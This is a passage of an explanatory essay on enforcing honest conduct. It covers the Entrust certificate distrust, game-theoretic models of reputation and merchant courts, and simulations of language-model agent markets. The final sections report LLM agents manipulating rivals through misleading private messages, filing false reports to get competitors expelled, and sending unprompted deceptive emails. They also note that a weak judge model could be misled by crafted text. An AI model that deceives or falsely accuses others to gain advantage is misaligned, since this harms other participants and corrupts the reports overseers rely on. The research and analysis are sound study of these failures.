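Mozilla's page also lists earlier incidents. In 2020 Entrust had issued certificates that broke a Mozilla rule and at first decided not to revoke them. It then promised not to make such a decision again and to plan revocations within the required time. Mozilla thought the new faults were relatively minor at first but that Entrust's response had made them much worse. It asked Entrust for a detailed report by 7 June, covering the causes, the broken promises and measurable plans for improvement.

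Entrust delivered a report on time and a fuller one on 21 June. Members of Mozilla's mailing list criticized both in detail. Mike Shaver, one of the most thorough critics, noted that Entrust had published a sample email to a customer with the instructions blacked out. The redacted text told the customer to select "Revoke within 30 days". Entrust denied hiding anything and replied that the 30-day choice was a standard option in its software, that it would revoke certificates earlier if their deadline came first, and that it had since added a three-day option.

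### Removal with notice

On 27 June, six days after the second report, Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates after 31 October. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) describes six years of compliance failures, unmet commitments and a lack of measurable progress. Google later moved the date to 11 November, which gave website owners four and a half months from the announcement to find another authority.

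Certificates issued before the cutoff remained valid in Chrome until they expired. Chrome judges their age by the timestamps in the logs' signed promises, so an authority can't avoid the cutoff just by backdating a certificate. Companies could also keep accepting Entrust's certificates on their own computers.

Wilkinson (2024) replied for Entrust on 1 July in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*. He called the decision disappointing but admitted that Entrust had misread the rules and granted customers delays that the rules didn't allow. He listed reforms, including a reorganised compliance team and new boards to review technical changes.

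Mozilla announced its own decision on 31 July, with a cutoff of 30 November. Wilson (2024) explained in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* that Entrust's new commitments were not meaningfully different from those it had broken. Mozilla accepted an arrangement under which Entrust would vet customers while another authority, SSL.com, issued the certificates and answered for any mistakes. It also hoped that Entrust would eventually regain Mozilla's confidence. Before Entrust could try, its rival Sectigo acquired its public certificate business, as Nick France told the mailing list in January in *Sectigo acquires Entrust business* (2025).

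In 2025, Chrome used the same method against two other authorities, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) again cites a pattern of failures and unmet commitments. Google announced the removal on 30 May with a cutoff of 31 July, which gave website owners only two months' notice.

A cutoff with notice suits an authority that is careless but not dangerous. SSLMate's *Entrust Distrust More Disruptive Than Intended* describes the cutoff's purpose as a graceful exit rather than security, and argues that browsers should have limited certificates' expiry dates instead of their issue dates. If an authority were knowingly helping impostors, browsers would have to remove it immediately, and its honest customers' websites would stop working.

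### A few judges and many readers

Entrust had a real chance to defend itself. It knew the accusations, answered them in public and submitted a second report after critics rejected the first. It was also obliged to reply, and its poor answers did it more damage than the link missing from its certificates. Browser makers had some reason to take the answers so seriously, because an authority whose private key is stolen may have to replace all its certificates within a day, and Entrust was struggling to replace 26,668 in two months. Leniency would also have rewarded authorities that put their customers' convenience ahead of the rules.

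The severity of the penalty is harder to defend by a fixed standard. Chrome's policy requires an authority's value to users to exceed the risk of keeping it, but there is no formula for either. There is no published threshold for how many late revocations lead to removal, and the notice period has varied from two months to more than four. An authority that disagrees cannot appeal to an independent body within the system.

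Power is also concentrated. One participant in the Mozilla discussion complained that Entrust changed its position only when Chrome's representative intervened. Google makes the browser, runs and audits some of the logs, and operates a certificate authority, so it was judging a competitor. Mozilla's similar verdict makes bias a less likely explanation. Public evidence also lets outsiders see if a browser maker punishes one authority for faults it tolerates in another. But they can't overrule the browser maker, and few people would change browsers over a missing certificate field.

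The system also depends on people reading the logs. Entrust began issuing the faulty certificates on 11 September 2023, so evidence accumulated in public for almost six months before Dickson reported it. The software Entrust used to check its certificates didn't test for this fault, but another program, pkilint, did.

One reader of the logs was enough to expose all 26,668 certificates because they shared a visible defect. But a certificate issued to an impostor can be correct in every field, and often only the domain's owner will know that it is false. If the owner is a small shop that neither reads the logs nor pays someone to do it, the certificate can go unnoticed in the public logs until it expires.

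## The law merchant: refusing to deal with proven cheats

Google and Mozilla could punish Entrust because websites need certificates that the major browsers accept. In a market of equals, no single trader has that power. If A and B publish their receipts for item 7, the seller suffers only if traders it never cheated also stop dealing with it. Each of those traders might give up a profitable trade, mostly for other people's benefit.

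### Why unharmed traders would punish

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, studied this problem with a model of medieval merchants who keep changing partners. In each round, a merchant deals honestly or cheats, perhaps by delivering worse cloth than the sample. His payoff depends on both choices:

| | Partner is honest | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
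| **He is honest** | 1 | −β |
| **He cheats** | α | 0 |

A trader earns more by cheating an honest partner than by dealing honestly with them (α > 1), but two honest traders together earn more than a cheat and a victim (α − β < 2). If α is 2 and β is 1, for example, the cheat earns 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, both get 0, the same as if they had refused to trade.

In a single trade, a trader gains more by cheating, whatever the partner does. Repeated trade can change this. The discount factor δ is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round, and it is close to 1 when traders meet often.

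Suppose everybody knows who broke the rules in the last round. The rule is to be honest, except that a trader in good standing cheats a partner who has just broken the rule. The offender must deal honestly in that round and accept the loss, which restores his standing. In the example, a cheat gains 1 now but gets −1 instead of 1 in the next round, a loss of 2. Honesty is better if 2δ is at least 1, so δ must be at least 0.5. The general condition is

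δ ≥ max[β/(1 + β), (α − 1)/(1 + β)].

The second term deters cheating. The first ensures that an offender accepts the punishment instead of cheating again to avoid it.

The trader who carries out the punishment was never harmed, but has two reasons to do it. First, it is profitable in this model, because cheating the repentant offender brings 2 instead of 1. Second, a trader who skips a punishment breaks the rule, and his next partner will punish him for it. Only the second reason applies to a boycott, since the punisher loses a trade. The community therefore needs to know who ignored the boycott as well as who cheated, but the receipts for item 7 prove only the original offence.

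### A judge with no power to collect

Merchants in a large community can't keep track of everyone's conduct. In the extreme case that Milgrom and colleagues consider, no two traders ever meet twice and nobody knows a partner's past, so everyone cheats every time.

They add a judge, called the law merchant after the medieval body of commercial law. The judge can't seize goods or jail anyone, but keeps a record of unpaid awards. Each round has five steps:

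1. Each trader may pay Q to ask the judge whether the partner has an unpaid award. Both traders learn who asked and what the judge answered.
2. They trade, honestly or not.
3. A victim who asked in step 1 may complain, at a cost of C. The judge always finds out the truth.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge orders the cheat to pay the victim an award J. Paying costs the cheat f(J), which may be more than J because moving wealth is expensive.
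5. The cheat pays or refuses. The judge records any refusal.

Traders in good standing always ask first. They refuse to deal with anyone who didn't ask or has an unpaid award, and are honest with everyone else. Victims complain, and cheats pay their first award. Nobody gains by departing from this behaviour if and only if

(1 − Q) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)].

The left side is the value of all future trade, since each round brings 1 minus the cost of asking. Suppose Q and C are both 0.5, δ is 0.8, and half of any payment is lost on the way, so that f(J) = 2J. Future trade is worth 0.5 × 0.8/0.2 = 2. With an award of 0.75:

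- Cheating gains 1 but leads to an award that costs 1.5 to pay.
- Complaining costs the victim 0.5 and brings in 0.75.
- Paying the award costs the cheat 1.5 and saves future trade worth 2.

A harsher award can be less effective. An award of 1.25 would cost the cheat 2.5, so he would rather leave the market than pay. The victim, expecting no money, wouldn't complain, so the judge would never hear of the offence. In this example, only awards between 0.5 and 1 work.

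Traders also have a selfish reason to ask about their partners. A trader who doesn't ask can't complain later, so his partner could cheat him without being punished. Each trader therefore helps enforce the boycott by protecting himself. Because nobody cheats when the condition holds, traders pay only for asking, not for complaints or awards.

The system can keep traders honest even when the temptation to cheat is strong. In one of the paper's examples, cheating pays seven times as much as honesty, asking takes a third of the profit from an honest trade, and complaining costs three times that profit. Honesty is still the best choice if δ is at least 0.9.

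With hard evidence, such as two contradictory receipts, establishing the truth takes almost no effort. But the award must still cost the cheat at least α − 1, and the boycott needs a reliable record of who has paid.

### Bribes and extortion

A dishonest judge could demand a bribe from an honest trader by threatening to report falsely that the trader has an unpaid award. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders may refuse to pay even if the judge is sure to carry out the threat. The traders expect that anyone who pays once will face demands in every later round, so someone who pays has no profitable future in the market and might as well cheat once and leave.

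In the example, paying a bribe B and then cheating brings 2 − 0.5 − B, which is at most 1.5. Refusing means losing one round but keeps future trade worth 2. The trader refuses, and the judge loses a fee and gains nothing. In general, this requires

α ≤ 1 + (1 − Q)(2δ − 1)/(1 − δ).

Here α is 2 and the right side is 2.5, so the condition holds. It is stricter than the condition for honest trade. In the paper's example where the temptation is sevenfold and δ is 0.9, the right side is only 6.33, so extortion could succeed.

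A trader with a real unpaid award poses a harder problem. If the judge hides the record, the trader can cheat again, earn up to α − Q, and share the money with the judge. Milgrom and colleagues call this the most difficult case and leave it unsolved. A public log of awards and payments, like the ones for certificates, would help other traders see when the judge's answer contradicted it.

Historians dispute the medieval example. Ogilvie and Edwards (2011), in *What lessons can we draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, concluded that the fairs' success and decline depended crucially on the policies of public authorities. An article on Naked Capitalism (2015) argues that the fairs had a dedicated public court and no private judges. Milgrom and colleagues themselves mention that officials controlled entry to the fairs and could jail cheats. The mathematics doesn't depend on the history, but the fairs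 are weak evidence that such a system can work without a public authority.

### When nobody knows who cheated

In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), the economist Michihiro Kandori asked how much cooperation is possible with far less information. Pei (2023) sets out the argument in *Lecture 16*. Traders meet at random, don't recognise their partners, and know only what happened in their own trades. Since a victim can't single out the cheat, Kandori has him cheat everyone from then on, as does each new victim. In a market of 16 traders, one offence could spread to everybody within four rounds. A sufficiently patient trader won't cheat first, because the cheating would eventually reach him too.

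The difficulty is that the first victim may prefer to stay honest rather than retaliate, since cheating others speeds up a collapse that will hurt him. Kandori proved that for any gain from cheating and any market size, victims will retaliate if traders are patient enough and the loss from being honest with a cheat is large enough. In large markets, the required loss becomes implausibly high. One mistake can also end all honest trade.

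In 1994 Glenn Ellison improved the design with random amnesties. After each round, a public random draw may restore everyone to honest trading. A victim then loses less by spreading the collapse, so he is more willing to retaliate. With the right chance of an amnesty, traders who are patient enough can sustain honesty for any gain and loss. The design tolerates occasional mistakes, but agents that always cheat remain a problem, because traders who think there are many such agents have little reason to be honest after an amnesty.

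Kandori also considered communities with more information. According to the abstract of *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a systematically updated label, such as a reputation or licence. Hard evidence can supply such a label. Traders who see two contradictory receipts know which seller to avoid and can keep dealing honestly with everyone else, provided the seller can't return under a new name.

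### Why victims keep quiet

Someone, usually the victim, still has to provide the evidence. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, found that permanent exclusion gives victims a reason to hide the evidence.

The simplest example has three people, Ann, Bob and Carol, who meet in pairs at random times. At each meeting, each person chooses an effort a, which costs them a² and benefits their partner by a + a². If both work, each gains a. Someone who shirks while their partner works gains a + a². Let λ be the rate at which each pair meets and r the rate at which people discount the future. Future cooperation with one partner is then worth (λ/r)a. For simplicity, let λ equal r.

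If only Bob punishes Ann for shirking on him, she gains a² today and loses future cooperation worth a, where a is the level of effort. She therefore works only if the effort is at most 1. If Carol always learned of the offence and punished Ann too, Ann would lose 2a and would work at any effort up to 2. When people have to pass on the news themselves, Ann might reach Carol before Bob does and shirk on her as well. This lowers the limit from 2 to 1.25, even if Bob always tells the truth.

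But Bob can gain by not reporting a cheat. Suppose Ann has shirked on him, and he now meets Carol, who doesn't know. If he tells her, they both exclude Ann for good and have only each other to work with. They can then sustain an effort of only 1, which is worth 1 today and 1 in the future, or 2 in total. If he says nothing, Carol works at 1.25 and he can shirk on her, which brings him 1.25 + 1.25², or about 2.8, so he hides Ann's offence and cheats Carol.

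Bob would be willing to punish Ann, but once she is excluded he has less to lose by cheating, because she was one of the people who could have punished him. Ali and Miller prove in general that permanent exclusion never gives anyone a higher expected payoff than they would get if each pair relied only on its own threats.

Forgiveness can solve this, because Bob has a reason to keep his own record clean if Ann will eventually return. With n people, temporary exclusion does strictly better than permanent exclusion whenever r < 2λ(n − 3). In this design, each offender returns at a separate random time. If everyone returned at once, a similar design would do no better than separate pairs.

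A public record that a meeting took place helps remove Bob's temptation. Signed receipts alone don't, because the model already assumes that people can withhold records of their meetings but can't forge them. If both partners sign and time-stamp a notice before each meeting and send it to a public register, Carol knows that Bob has met Ann and can ask for the details. An innocent person would supply them, so she can treat silence as a sign of guilt, and permanent exclusion works again. This fails if people can prove only when they met, because Ann and Bob would both claim that the meeting had gone well.

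The law merchant system also reduces the victim's temptation by paying victims who complain and letting a cheat who has paid return to the market. PeerReview doesn't compensate victims, and its verdict of "exposed" is permanent, so an operator who can reprogram its nodes might sometimes prefer to hold evidence back.

### Evidence has to arrive in time

A victim who is willing to report an offence may still be unable to reach anyone who will deal with the offender again. Vilaça and Rodrigues (2016), in *Accountability in Dynamic Networks*, studied programs that exchange messages in a network whose connections keep changing. They proved that accountability requires "timely punishments". After every exchange between i and j, news of any offence by i must be able to travel from j to somebody who then meets i, within a fixed number of rounds and by a route that i can't block.

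Delay matters because agents discount future losses. If δ is 0.9, a loss of 10 that arrives after 30 rounds has a present value of about 0.42. Some file-sharing networks do not meet the condition at all. Users with similar interests trade often with one another and rarely with anyone else, so a user who cheats a stranger from another group may never meet anyone who hears about it.

Timely punishments are enough when messages are worth far more than the resources used to send them, as with short secret keys. When the difference is smaller, as with large files, the agents who could punish an offence also need enough information to coordinate, so that one offence doesn't lead to too many punishments. Vilaça and Rodrigues show that this is possible in networks that stay connected, if agents know how many neighbours their own neighbours have.

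Agents along the route can't alter signed evidence, but they can refuse to pass it on. A public log avoids this problem if traders check it before they deal, as the merchants check with the judge.

### Paying monitors without fines

Some violations have no victim with an interest in reporting them. For example, an agent might post copyrighted images on a shared website, and someone has to check the posts. Ethereum ties its reporting reward to the offender's bond, but many open systems hold no bonds and can't collect fines from agents that leave and return under a new identity.

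*Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) proposes paying monitors from access fees instead. An agent needs one token to submit a post. Agents that hold fewer than k tokens volunteer to check it, and the system picks one of them at random as the monitor. The monitor earns tokens only if it finds a violation.

Suppose a fraction b of posts break the rules by accident. The reward for finding such a post is 1/b tokens. If b is 0.2, a monitor earns 5 tokens in one check out of five, or 1 token per check on average, which equals the fee for one post. To keep the number of tokens constant, each fee goes to a randomly chosen agent, and another randomly chosen agent with enough tokens pays each reward. Newcomers start with no tokens, so creating a new identity doesn't bring free posts.

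With enough patient agents, no agent can gain more than a negligible amount by deviating from this scheme, and monitors catch every accidental violation. But they cannot catch every deliberate one. If they did, nobody would submit bad posts, so monitors would earn nothing and stop checking, and bad posts would become profitable again.

Alechina and colleagues therefore aim for a small, fixed rate of violations. Suppose a good post is worth 1 to its author and a bad one is worth κ = 4. Once the author submits a post, the system checks it with probability 1 − 1/κ, or three quarters. A bad post gets through a quarter of the time, so it is worth 1 on average, the same as a good one. The system checks more often when violations exceed the target and less often when they fall below it. With a target of 1%, the reward is 100 tokens. The designer can set the target as low as they like, but monitors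 depend on some violations for their income.

If agents have too many tokens, nobody needs to earn more, so nobody volunteers. In simulations with 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens settled quickly and stayed stable. But the simulated agents followed the volunteering rule automatically, so this doesn't show that real operators would.

The scheme depends on hard evidence. It assumes that every check detects any violation and that anyone can verify the finding almost instantly. A monitor therefore can't earn a reward by accusing an innocent agent, so nobody has to check monitors for false reports. Two partners could still agree that one will post something forbidden for the other to find. Random selection makes this unprofitable, because the pair is as likely to pay the reward as to receive it.

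### A market of 18 language-model agents

These theories assume that agents calculate their interests correctly. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested how language models behave. They put 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents in a simulated market for 200 rounds and instructed each to maximise only its own total utility.

Each agent could make one of three goods, at a cost of 1 per unit, and gained 3 for each unit it consumed of the other two. An agent that made two units and swapped them for one unit of each of the other goods therefore earned 6 − 2 = 4. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. The agents could always send private and public messages. From round 51, the researchers added programmed cheats that never delivered, reaching 16 by round 151.

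In one version of the market, victims could pay 1 to file a complaint with a court, which checked it against a public ledger of trades. A guilty agent paid 5 and the victim received 3, while a false or invalid complaint cost the accuser another 2. The experiment also tested six other mechanisms and a market with messages only. The table shows the average honest agent's total utility over the rounds.

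| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Cutting links to cheats | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Court | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

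The court did 30% worse than no mechanism. Ng and Shen report that the filing fee and the risk of a fine discouraged complaints, so cheats rarely faced prosecution. Yet a victim gained a net 2 from a successful complaint and lost 3 from a failed one, so filing was worthwhile if the chance of success was above 60%. With the ledger as proof, a real victim's chance should have been much higher. The award exceeded the cost of complaining, as the law merchant requires, but the agents apparently didn't act on that incentive.

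A market with an unused court should also perform about as well as it would without one. This market was far behind in the first 50 rounds, before any programmed cheats arrived, and the low number of complaints doesn't explain why.

The court also lacked the law merchant's main penalty, the boycott. A convicted agent paid a fine but could keep trading, and no fine could deter cheats programmed never to deliver. Letting agents cut links was closer to a boycott. Agents could see public reputation scores, drop partners that cheated and ask for new ones, and they earned 12% more than with messages alone. Agents that had reputation scores but couldn't drop partners did slightly worse than with messages alone. The scores also changed slowly. Each new score was 90% the old score and 10% the latest result, so a trader with a perfect score of 1 still had 0.9 after cheating once.

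Mediation clearly worked best. If both sides handed a trade to the mediator, it exchanged the goods simultaneously, so neither could cheat. It charged nothing, and agents used it for 57.8% of trades. Mediation prevents violations instead of punishing them, but it requires a neutral party that everyone trusts to carry out the exchange. In the simulation, the software filled that role. Rival operators would have to agree on who runs the mediator, and it couldn't detect a hidden defect in a machine part.

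The researchers ran each version only once, so the smaller differences, such as the 9% gap between reputation scores and messages alone, may be due to chance. In a later test of mediation, they replaced the programmed cheats with language-model saboteurs given only basic instructions, and honest agents' utility rose by 14%. Ng and Shen think the saboteurs gave the others more opportunities to trade, but random variation could also explain the increase.

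The most effective saboteurs reduced honest agents' utility by 13.3%. They flooded the market with offers they never meant to honour, and sent private messages that cited real trades and added a motive for them. One might tell an agent that a regular partner was saving its best prices for somebody else. The public ledger let honest agents check the trades but not the motives. Between rounds 51 and 100, honest agents made 28.5% fewer trades with one another than they had alongside the programmed cheats.

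## Peer reporting among language-model agents, and its abuse

The saboteurs in that simulated market could damage a rival's relationships but couldn't expel it. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) gave language-model agents a way to get others expelled. Any agent could report another for breaking the community's rules, and the platform could remove the accused for the rest of the run. A report named the target and gave a written reason, but contained no proof. In four of the five versions they tested, another language model judged whether the report was true.

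### Three competitions

In the marketing simulation, each agent advertised one product. Every round, it wrote a post of up to 200 words. Each of 64 simulated users, also language models, then picked a favourite post or none. An agent's reward was the number of users who picked its post. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, banned deception, discrimination and similar abuses.

In the chatbot simulation, the platform paired agents at random each round and gave both the same user request. Five simulated users voted for the better answer, and the winner earned one point. The rules came from OpenAI's policies and required answers to be safe, helpful and accurate.

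In the fishing simulation, up to 20 agents shared a lake with 3,000 fish, and each could take up to 100 per round. If P fish remain after a harvest, the stock grows by

0.3 × P × (1 − P/3,000),

which is never more than 225. If 20 agents all take 100, they leave 1,000 fish, which grow to 1,200, and a second harvest of this size destroys the fishery. The rules, based on a United Nations code of conduct, called for sustainable fishing but set no quota. Everyone could see what the others had caught.

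Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds, with half the agents good and half bad. Ye and Steinhardt made bad agents in two ways. They fine-tuned (further trained) a large model on examples of bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with fishing, advertising or reporting. They also instructed a model with one of three prompts. The first told it to win at all costs and didn't mention reporting, the second hinted that the enforcement system could eliminate competitors, and the third explicitly told it to file reports to eliminate them.

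The researchers used a language model's labels as the ground truth for which agents had broken the rules. The model, GPT-5-mini, read each agent's output, including its private reasoning, and labelled the agent a violator if it found a clear violation in any round.

### False reports against rivals

Under the simplest mechanism, the platform removed every agent that anyone reported. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the fine-tuned bad agents filed more false reports than accurate ones, and the platform removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained or told the bad agents to file false reports. One decided to report the seller of a similar product because "it's always good to eliminate competition". The same pattern appeared with bad agents fine-tuned from a different developer's model.

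The chatbot result is a little less spontaneous than it looks. In early trials the agents rarely reported anyone, so the researchers added a sentence telling all of them to think about improving their place on the leaderboard and about whether their last opponent had broken a rule. An agent could easily connect reporting an opponent with moving up the leaderboard. But only the chatbot simulation included this hint, so it doesn't explain the false reports in marketing.

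In fishing, the fine-tuned agents' reports were mostly accurate, likely because an agent gains most by removing the rival that takes the most fish, and that rival is probably breaking the rules. In marketing, an agent gains just as much by removing an honest competitor with a popular post as by removing a dishonest one.

However, the agents didn't calculate this advantage carefully. Suppose 16 marketing agents share the 64 users equally, so each gets 4. Removing one rival frees 4 users for the other 15 agents, or about 0.27 each. With 64 agents, removing a rival frees only one user, and each survivor gains 0.016. False reporting should have become much less attractive, but its rate hardly changed with the number of agents. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that false reports may be worthwhile whenever the system allows them. Their other suggestion, which fits these figures better, is that current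 models can't adjust their strategy to the intensity of competition.

Agents with the win-at-all-costs prompt were less selective about whom they reported. In fishing, they reported so many others that most of the population was gone within three rounds.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt call the simplest mechanism Naive. The second, Checked, sends every report to a judge, a small language model that reads the reporter's reason and the accused's last three rounds of public actions. The platform removes the accused only if the judge finds a clear violation. But an agent that files a false report loses nothing when the judge rejects it, and can file another in the next round.

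The third mechanism, Backfire, removes the reporter if the judge rejects the report.

The fourth, RepVote, gives each agent a reputation as a reporter. If the judge has accepted v of its reports and rejected f, its reputation is

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A newcomer starts with a reputation of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a running total against the accused, and the judge examines the case only when the total reaches 2/3. One newcomer can trigger a check alone, but an agent with a record of false reports needs support from others or must report repeatedly.

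Under this formula, an agent can hide false reports among accurate ones and keep its reputation above 2/3 forever, as long as fewer than a third of its reports are false. One remedy is to count each false report three times, replacing f with 3f. The fifth mechanism, EscRepVote, goes further by weighting each false report more heavily than the last. The first counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9 and so on, which replaces f with 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f).

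For an agent with ten valid and ten false reports, the three formulas give very different scores:

| Update | Weight of ten false reports | Calculation | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric (RepVote) | 10 | 12 / (13 + 10) | 0.52 |
| Asymmetric | 30 | 12 / (13 + 30) | 0.28 |
| Escalating (EscRepVote) | 165 | 12 / (13 + 165) | 0.07 |

Two reports from agents like this one are enough to trigger a check under the symmetric formula. The asymmetric formula requires three reports, and the escalating formula requires ten. If the agent continues to lie half the time, its score settles near 0.5 under the symmetric formula and 0.25 under the asymmetric, but falls towards zero under the escalating. An agent that files 300 reports can keep at least its starting reputation with 100 false reports under the symmetric formula, 42 under the asymmetric and 9 under the escalating.

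Reputation is used only to limit how many chances a liar gets to benefit from the judge's mistakes, not to decide whether the accused is guilty. If each check has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly convicting an innocent agent, ten checks give that agent a 65% chance of being removed.

The judge's role also explains how RepVote can work when half the agents are bad. Only the judge's findings change a reputation, so bad agents can't vouch for one another's reports. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes simulations in which agents rate one another directly. Slanderers who gave honest peers the lowest rating did almost no harm as a minority, but as they approached half the population, the system wrongly flagged nearly everyone they slandered.

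### Which mechanism worked best

A mechanism should remove many violators and few innocent agents. Ye and Steinhardt plotted the share of violators removed against the share of innocent agents removed after each round. They divided the area under this curve (AUC) by the area that random removals would give, and called the result normalized AUC. A score of 1 is no better than chance. A mechanism that removes 60% of violators and 20% of innocent agents, each at a steady rate over the same rounds, scores 3.

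The table shows averages over eight runs.

| Bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Marketing** | | | | | |
| Fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Given a hint | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| **Chatbot** | | | | | |
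| Fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Given a hint | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| **Fishing** | | | | | |
| Fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Given a hint | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

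EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and its lowest score was 1.77. In eight settings, it also used less computation for checks than Checked did, because many reports from discredited agents never reached the judge.

Backfire won more settings outright, five against EscRepVote's four. It did best against agents that flooded the platform with false reports, since those agents got themselves removed. But in the chatbot simulation with fine-tuned agents it scored only 0.72, which was the worst result in the table and worse than picking agents at random.

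### The price of punishing failed accusations

The judge can reject a report because the reporter lied, the reporter made an honest mistake, or the judge made a mistake. Backfire removes the reporter in all three cases. If each of an honest agent's reports has a 20% chance of being rejected, an agent that files ten has an 89% chance of removal, while one that never reports anyone is safe from this penalty. Among honest agents, the most conscientious reporters therefore tend to be removed first. When bad agents with the win-at-all-costs prompt competed in marketing, Backfire removed about as many violators as EscRepVote but roughly twice as many innocent agents.

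A calculating agent would respond by keeping quiet. In the marketing example with 16 agents and ten rounds left, an agent that gets a rival removed gains about 2.7 users, but it would lose 40 if it were removed itself. It should therefore report only if it is at least 94% sure that the judge will agree. This threshold deters liars, but also an honest witness who is 90% sure. The filing fee and fines in Ng and Shen's court seem to have discouraged victims in a similar way.

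EscRepVote separates the two penalties. A false report makes the platform give less attention to the reporter, but never gets the reporter removed. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) takes a similar approach to people who misuse complaint systems. Under Article 23, quoted in Prighter's *Measures and protection against misuse*, online platforms must warn people who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" complaints and then stop processing their complaints for a reasonable period.

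But the penalty for each rejected report keeps growing, which eventually hurts honest reporters too. An agent whose reports the judge accepts 95% of the time has ten rejections after 200 reports and a reputation of 0.54, below a newcomer's 2/3. After 1,000 reports, it has 50 rejections and a reputation of 0.20. The simulations were probably too short to show this, but on a permanent platform the most active honest reporters would gradually lose their influence, while a discredited liar could return under a new name with a newcomer's reputation.

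One remedy is to forgive the errors that honest participants normally make. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to protect sellers from mistaken complaints. In its simulated marketplace, a platform can see how often customers complain about a seller but not whether the complaints are justified. Lowering every seller's rating in proportion to complaints would also penalise honest sellers. The platform therefore ignores complaints up to slightly above the rate that honest sellers receive, and penalises only the excess.

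A platform could treat reporters the same way, for example by ignoring an agent's rejected reports unless they exceed 5% of its total. An abuser could exploit this allowance, but only by filing 19 accurate reports for every false one. The platform would also have to know the normal error rate, which is hard to estimate if half its reporters are lying.

The agents in these simulations saw who had been removed but not who had reported whom. This secrecy protects reporters from retaliation. In another simulation, described in *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026), offenders attacked the agents that had reported them. However, *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020), an economic analysis of accusations, warns that someone with a grudge can secretly accuse an innocent person and hope that others will do the same. EscRepVote reduces this danger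 because the platform knows who filed each report and can hold it against them without telling the accused.

### Simplified agents and fallible judges

Agents on a real platform would not divide so cleanly into good and bad. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) describes a commerce simulation in which a classifier flagged only 12.6% of the agents' emails, mostly for false factual claims. But nearly three quarters of the agents sent at least one flagged email during a run, although nobody had prompted them to deceive. If one clear violation were enough for removal, such a platform would lose most of its traders.

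The labels behind the scores are also uncertain. In Ye and Steinhardt's comparison, GPT-5-mini missed between a fifth and a quarter of the violators that a stronger model found. The scores also count any removal of a violator as a success, even if the report that led to it was invented.

The judge that handled reports during the runs was much weaker still, with 0.6 billion parameters against 80 billion for most of the agents. The researchers chose it because a large model would be too expensive to run on every report. The judge reads the reporter's reason and the accused's posts, so a clever agent could write either to mislead it. The experiments didn't test such attacks.

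Removal was also the only punishment for a violation. Real platforms can suspend an agent for a few rounds or show its posts to fewer users. These milder penalties would do less harm to a wrongly convicted agent, but they would also give agents less reason to avoid violations. Ye and Steinhardt leave open how to balance these effects.

### What signed evidence would change

Signatures alone would have changed very little in these simulations. The platform already had an accurate record of every post, answer and catch, and the judge saw the accused's real actions. Liars could call a genuine post deceptive, so they didn't need to forge anything.

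Evidence would have helped more if the rules had been more precise. A signed record of a 90-fish catch proves how many fish an agent took, but not that it broke a rule to fish sustainably. If 20 agents had agreed on a limit of 11 fish each, their total catch would have been at most 220, just below the most the lake can regrow in a round. A signed record of a 12-fish catch would then have proved a violation to everyone without a judge having to interpret the rule.

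Some advertising rules could work the same way. Suppose each seller must sign a product description before the competition starts. If a seller signs that a speaker isn't waterproof and then posts that it is, the two statements contradict each other like the receipts for item 7. But no signed document can prove whether a post shames people about their bodies, or whether a chatbot's advice was helpful.

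The dilemma over failed accusations mostly disappears when violations can be proved. A reporter can run the same check as everyone else before filing, so it has little excuse for submitting evidence that fails. The platform could then impose Backfire's penalty with much less risk to honest reporters, or discard invalid reports, as Ethereum does. It would still need a milder penalty for accusations that depend on a judge's opinion, and it would have to run the judge honestly, since a dishonest platform could fabricate convictions.

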